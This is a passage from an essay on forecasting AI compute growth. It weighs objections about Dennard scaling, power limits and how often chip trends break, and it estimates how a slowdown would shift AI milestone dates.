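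Past success in finding new routes is therefore good evidence that improvement will continue in some form. It is much weaker evidence about whether the rate over the next five years will be 49 percent a year or 20 percent, and the dates in an AI scenario depend on that rate.

### AI never needed faster clocks

Another objection is that the end of Dennard scaling is irrelevant to AI. Most operations in a neural network can run at the same time, so developers could use more arithmetic units instead of faster ones. Nearly all the growth in AI computing came after clock speeds stalled. Anyone who concluded in 2005 that AI would soon run out of computing power would have been badly wrong.

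This is a good argument against expecting the same break again. But clock speeds stalled because of heat, and using more chips in parallel does not remove that constraint. It spreads the heat over more silicon, and total electricity use rises with the number of chips. The power needs of leading AI supercomputers are doubling every year, and Pilz and colleagues project that the leading machine of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce and more than any existing industrial site uses. They expect power to be the main constraint on further growth, ahead of money and the supply of chips.

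Companies can work around this kind of constraint, unlike the one in 2004, which no affordable cooling system could remove. An AI company that needs another gigawatt can buy turbines, build elsewhere or split a training run among several sites, though each option takes money or time. The computation a dollar buys, with power and buildings included, would therefore probably fall gradually, and the decline would be harder to see in a series of chip prices.

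### One case or several?

The last objection is that a single dramatic failure is weak evidence of how often trends fail. People remember clock speed because its trend broke, but they rarely write about the many technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data that kept getting cheaper at about the usual rate.

Other chip trends besides clock speed have also broken. Supply voltage and gate length stalled at around the same time, growth in single-processor performance slowed by about half, and DRAM density and the size of on-chip memory cells followed later. These cases are not all independent, because leakage and heat explain the breaks in clock speed, voltage, gate length and single-processor performance. They still show that sharp slowdowns are fairly common among the quantities that make up computing performance, although transistor counts and performance per dollar slowed more gently.

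It is safer to use several comparisons than one, weighting each by how closely its causes resemble those of the trend in question, and then to adjust for what is known about the particular case. Technologies in general suggest an 11 to 18 percent chance of five slow years. Chip trends suggest a similar figure. Clock speed rose for about 33 years before it stalled, and DRAM density rose for about 40 before it slowed. If a chip trend breaks once in 35 years on average, the chance of a break in any five-year period is about 13 percent.

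Growth could continue because companies now spend far more on developing AI chips than they did a decade ago, and because Nvidia's large profit margin leaves room for prices to fall even if the technology stalls. But much of the past gain came from steps that designers can take only once, and Wright's law suggests that improvement would slow if spending slowed. The reasons to expect a slowdown seem somewhat stronger over five years, so a probability of about one in four that growth averages 20 percent or less is reasonable. That last adjustment is a judgement, and a careful person could defend half that figure or nearly double it.

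A one-in-four chance of a break adds only about two months to the expected date of a milestone five years away, as long as spending keeps growing at its recent pace. If spending growth fell to 1.5-fold a year, the same milestone would be ten years away even without a break, and the same chance of a break would add about eleven months.
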